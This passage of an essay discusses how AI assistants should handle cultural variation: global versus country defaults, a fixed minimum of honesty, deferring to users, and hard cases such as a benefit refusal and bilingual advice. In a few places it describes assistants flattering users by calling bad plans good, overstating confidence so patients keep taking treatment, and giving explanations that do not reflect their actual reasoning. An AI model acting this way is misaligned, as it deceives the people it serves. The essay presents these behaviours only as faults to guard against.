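Choosing a good global default matters more than varying it by country. Suppose a developer has unknowingly set the default to the average of one unusual country, two between-country standard deviations from the world average. With a country share of 8%, the error rises from 100 to 132. Moving the default to the world average removes those 32 points, and giving every country its own default removes only another 8. The developer can make the first change without guessing anything about a particular user.

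### Five policies

If a model's default is the same everywhere, people can check it. Users in Lagos and Leeds who ask the same question get answers produced under the same rules, and a journalist can compare the answers. But whoever writes a uniform rule may have only some people in mind. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) argues that a model deployed in a hundred countries applies one population's moral defaults in all of them. The countries furthest from those defaults also tend to have the least data, computing power and access to developers needed to correct them. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares five English-speaking countries with 70 others and concludes that models treat Anglophone norms as the default. Users elsewhere must supply context that an American or an Australian can leave out.

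Country defaults would spare those users that work. Training can produce such defaults, at least in part. In *PLURAL* (2026), models trained on country-level values matched their target countries better in both automated tests and human evaluations, but they still resembled one another much more than the countries did. Locally developed models do not necessarily match better. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared small models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi with leading general models. None of the three matched local values better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini on the main measure, and the Arabic model's average score was below zero. The models' small size may partly explain these results.

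The greatest danger of country defaults is that they stereotype people, as *PLURAL* acknowledges. A wrong guess can be worse than no guess. *The Culture Within* reports that models without information about a local norm gave incomplete answers, while models given a false norm were confidently wrong. Scanlon's theory helps explain a moral objection as well. A person can reasonably reject a rule that distributes burdens by race, even if a random rule would burden someone just as much, because it is disrespectful to use race as the basis. Similarly, an Egyptian who asks a plain question and gets an answer written for "Egyptians" has some cause for complaint, even if most of her neighbours would have liked it. Her complaint is weaker, because nationality is not race and a default that she can change is a light burden.

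Adapting to the individual avoids much of this, because most of the variation is between individuals. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do it. It assumes that people usually ask for a reason when something has surprised them, so the most useful explanation is the part of the machine's reasoning that the person does not know or does not share. In its example, a household robot leaves a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner asks why. She already knows that the cake must stay cool, so the useful answer is that it is too big for the fridge. The robot estimates what she knows from the current situation, its general knowledge, what it knows about her and its memory of their past exchanges.

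Spillner and colleagues also divide the robot's rules into those that nobody can edit, such as basic safety rules, and those that users can change. A robot from a Western company might assume that people eat on chairs at a table, and a family that eats on the floor could correct it. A chat assistant could let users change how it explains things in the same way. If it usually begins with a list of pros and cons, it could drop the list for a user who says she finds it cold.

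However, a model that adapts to a person's reactions may learn to agree with her. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, and distinguish adapting the presentation from changing the answer. If OQ's business plan is likely to fail, an assistant may choose examples from her trade and soften its tone, but it should not call the plan good just because she reacts badly to criticism. Some people do not want a model to adapt to them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that about 1% of respondents explicitly rejected personalisation, while 12% asked for some kind of customisation.

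The business that deploys a model often knows things that neither the developer nor the model does. A Kenyan bank knows its regulator, its customers' usual questions and which employees can reverse a refusal. It can also test several versions of a refusal letter on customers. But the bank's interests can conflict with an applicant's, and it might choose the kind of empty reassurance that raised fairness ratings in the German experiment with refusal letters.

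Business settings can also have unintended effects. A company might tell its assistant to give one direct answer just to keep replies short. When Wang and Suresh gave that instruction, the share of answers that assumed a single country's rules rose from 37% to 76% for American models and from 44% to 72% for Chinese ones. Other settings may have too little effect. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* reports that a paragraph describing a country's values barely moved the model from its default, so a business that added one could wrongly believe it had adapted its assistant to local users.

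Under a fixed minimum, the developer guarantees a few things to every user and lets the rest vary. The minimum could be that stated reasons are faithful, that the model discloses doubts that matter, and that people can reach a human when the stakes are high. Length, tone, examples and the order of points could then follow the user's wishes or the business's settings. Kazeev and Phan defend a similar division, in which models should be as competent as possible within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt language, register and conventions freely. Because these are limits, a model may not be even slightly dishonest to give a more useful or popular answer.

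Scanlon's theory supports a minimum of this kind. To judge whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, Scanlon considers what people in her position generally have reason to want, not her unusual tastes. A loan applicant in Jakarta has as much reason as one in Berlin to want the true grounds for a refusal, whether or not she enjoys reading explanations, because she cannot correct a mistake that the lender has hidden from her.

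Critics can reply that the people who write the minimum have a culture too. This objection is stronger for some items than for others. What counts as high stakes varies, since an insult to an elder may be a small matter in one family and end a relationship in another. Kazeev and Phan also require lawfulness, which is a problem where governments require models to endorse particular claims. They accept that a developer must then either comply or leave the market. The requirement not to give false reasons is easier to defend across cultures, because politeness may call for silence or an indirect answer, and a model can give either without stating a false reason.

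When a language model explains its reasoning, it may not describe what produced its answer. Until developers can solve this technical problem, the minimum should at least forbid a model from presenting a justification as an explanation. For example, a model could say "These points favour seeing a debt adviser", which the user can check, instead of "I recommended an adviser because of these points", which the model may be unable to support.

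The five policies are compatible, and the evidence favours combining them as follows. Every user would get the fixed minimum. The rest of the default would start out the same for everyone. The developer would choose that starting point by testing it on people in many countries, and the model would then adjust it in response to the conversation. The model would use a person's country to find the right law or service. Businesses could change the form of an answer but not remove the minimum.

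### When to yield to the user

A model also has to decide whether to defer to the user's judgement and whether to refer her to a human. Average preferences are a worse guide to these decisions than to length or tone, because some mistakes are more serious than others. A user who wanted a firm recommendation on a personal decision can ask for one if the assistant leaves the choice to her, but a user who is wrong about the dose of a medicine may never find out if the assistant defers to her.

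Demand for reasons is a particularly poor guide where people trust machines most. They may ask for few reasons and little checking because they expect the answer to be right, as the research on AI authority in India suggests. A developer that supplied reasons in proportion to demand would give these users the fewest chances to notice a mistake. It is uncertain how often this happens, because patients in the hospital survey who trusted AI more did not consistently care less about understanding it. But the risk is of explaining too little, not too much, which is a reason not to lower the minimum where people seem content.

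The opposite mistake is to press reasons and warnings on someone who has declined them. An adult who wants a recipe, or a quick opinion on a job offer, can decide how much she wants to know. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images because both deceive people, the first to win their approval and the second for their own good. Their example is a system that exaggerates its confidence in a treatment because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it. They would allow a model, like an honest clinician, to choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up, but not to invent anything.

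A thought experiment from the debate about Scanlon's theory helps distinguish informing people from controlling them. A city has to remove hazardous waste. It can warn everyone to stay indoors, but some people will come to look and damage their lungs. Or it can remove the waste secretly, which will injure fewer people but give none of them a chance to protect themselves. Scanlon's defenders favour the warning despite the additional injuries. They argue that everybody has reason to object if officials hide important information because they think the public cannot handle it. An assistant acts like those officials if it conceals its doubts so that a nervous patient will take her tablets.

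The same theory explains why the assistant need not make her read anything. Scanlon thinks what matters is having the opportunity to choose under good enough conditions, whether or not one uses it. Someone who knew the deadline for collecting her theatre tickets but forgot has no complaint. By analogy, an assistant that clearly offers its reasons has usually done enough, even if the user ignores the offer. But the offer must be easy to see and in words she understands, and the assistant should repeat it if the stakes rise.

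An assistant may still need to express doubt when a user wants no explanation, because doubt is often part of the answer. Suppose a user asks whether she can take two medicines together and adds that she wants no explanation. If the assistant is unsure, a plain "yes" would overstate its confidence. "Probably, but check with a pharmacist first" conveys the doubt and is short enough to respect her request. Since Japanese users discount common hedges, the developer should test in each language whether people understand that the doubt is serious.

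A model that defers only when users object will favour people who object readily, as appeals against official decisions do. The model could reduce this problem by inviting corrections, for example by asking whether it has misunderstood anything about the user's situation. This would help confident users too, because they also know facts that the model does not. The model should then defer on facts the user is in a position to know, such as what her brother said, but not on interest rates just because she has repeated herself.

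A fixed requirement to direct users to a human can call for different words in different places, because a referral is useful only if the user can reach someone. "See a doctor" doesn't help much if the nearest clinic is a day's journey away. The model would help more by describing the symptoms that make the journey urgent and, if it knows the user's country, naming a telephone service that exists there.

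### Three hard cases

A man asks an assistant to write to his niece on behalf of the family, explaining why she should give up her university place to care for her grandmother. An assistant with defaults set for a supposedly collectivist country might accept him as the family's spokesman, while one with defaults modelled on individualist users might lecture him about his niece's independence. Adapting to the individual user would not solve the problem either, because the assistant would be adapting to the uncle, and his niece is the one who needs a reason.

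Rawls's view of the family offers a middle course. He holds that political principles should not dictate how families run themselves, and he accepts a traditional division of labour if it is fully voluntary. But he also holds that adult family members are equal citizens first, and that the family cannot take away their rights. The assistant could therefore help the uncle argue from duty, gratitude and the grandmother's needs. It should not write that the whole family agrees unless the uncle has said so, and it should frame the letter as a request that the niece can answer. Rawls was describing constitutional democracies, so a user elsewhere might not accept his authority. Scanlon's theory does not depend on that setting. The niece would carry the heaviest burden, and under his theory her uncle cannot withdraw her objection for her.

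In another case, a woman pastes in a letter refusing her unemployment benefit and writes, "Just tell me if it's a no. I don't want the reasons." The assistant should tell her it is a no and add one sentence saying that she can appeal and by what date, since she declined only the reasons. Wang and Suresh cite a guide which warns that general chatbots miss deadlines in British employment disputes and apply law from the wrong country. An assistant that inferred her country from her language could make the same mistake. Because the appeal deadline depends on the country, the assistant should take it from the letter or ask where she lives.

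The answer changes if the user is an official who wants the assistant to draft a refusal without reasons. The claimant has not declined an explanation, and the official cannot do so for her. The refusal also exercises state power over someone's income, and public justification applies most clearly to that kind of decision. The assistant should ask for the grounds and include them, or tell the official that the letter is incomplete. If a law forbids disclosing some of the grounds, the assistant following Kazeev and Phan's approach would omit as little as possible and, where the law allows, state that something is missing. A business setting that removed reasons from all such letters would breach the fixed minimum.

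Finally, a woman who speaks Hindi and English asks in both languages whether she should lend her brother money. The Hindi answer emphasises the family's harmony and advises her to lend it, while the English answer emphasises her savings and advises her not to. The defence of giving different reasons to different people does not apply here, because both answers are for the same woman in the same situation. At least one answer has left out something that matters to her, and she would be unlikely to notice if she used only one language.

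Some differences between the two answers would be harmless. Hindi may call for a more respectful form of address, and a proverb may work in only one of the languages. The answers could also begin with different considerations, as long as both covered all the important ones. But the facts, the degree of doubt and the recommendation should be the same unless she has given different information. Developers can test for this by asking the same questions in both languages and having bilingual reviewers separate differences in wording from differences in substance. They could also apply Rawls's demand for openness by asking whether they would be willing to show her both answers and explain why they differ.
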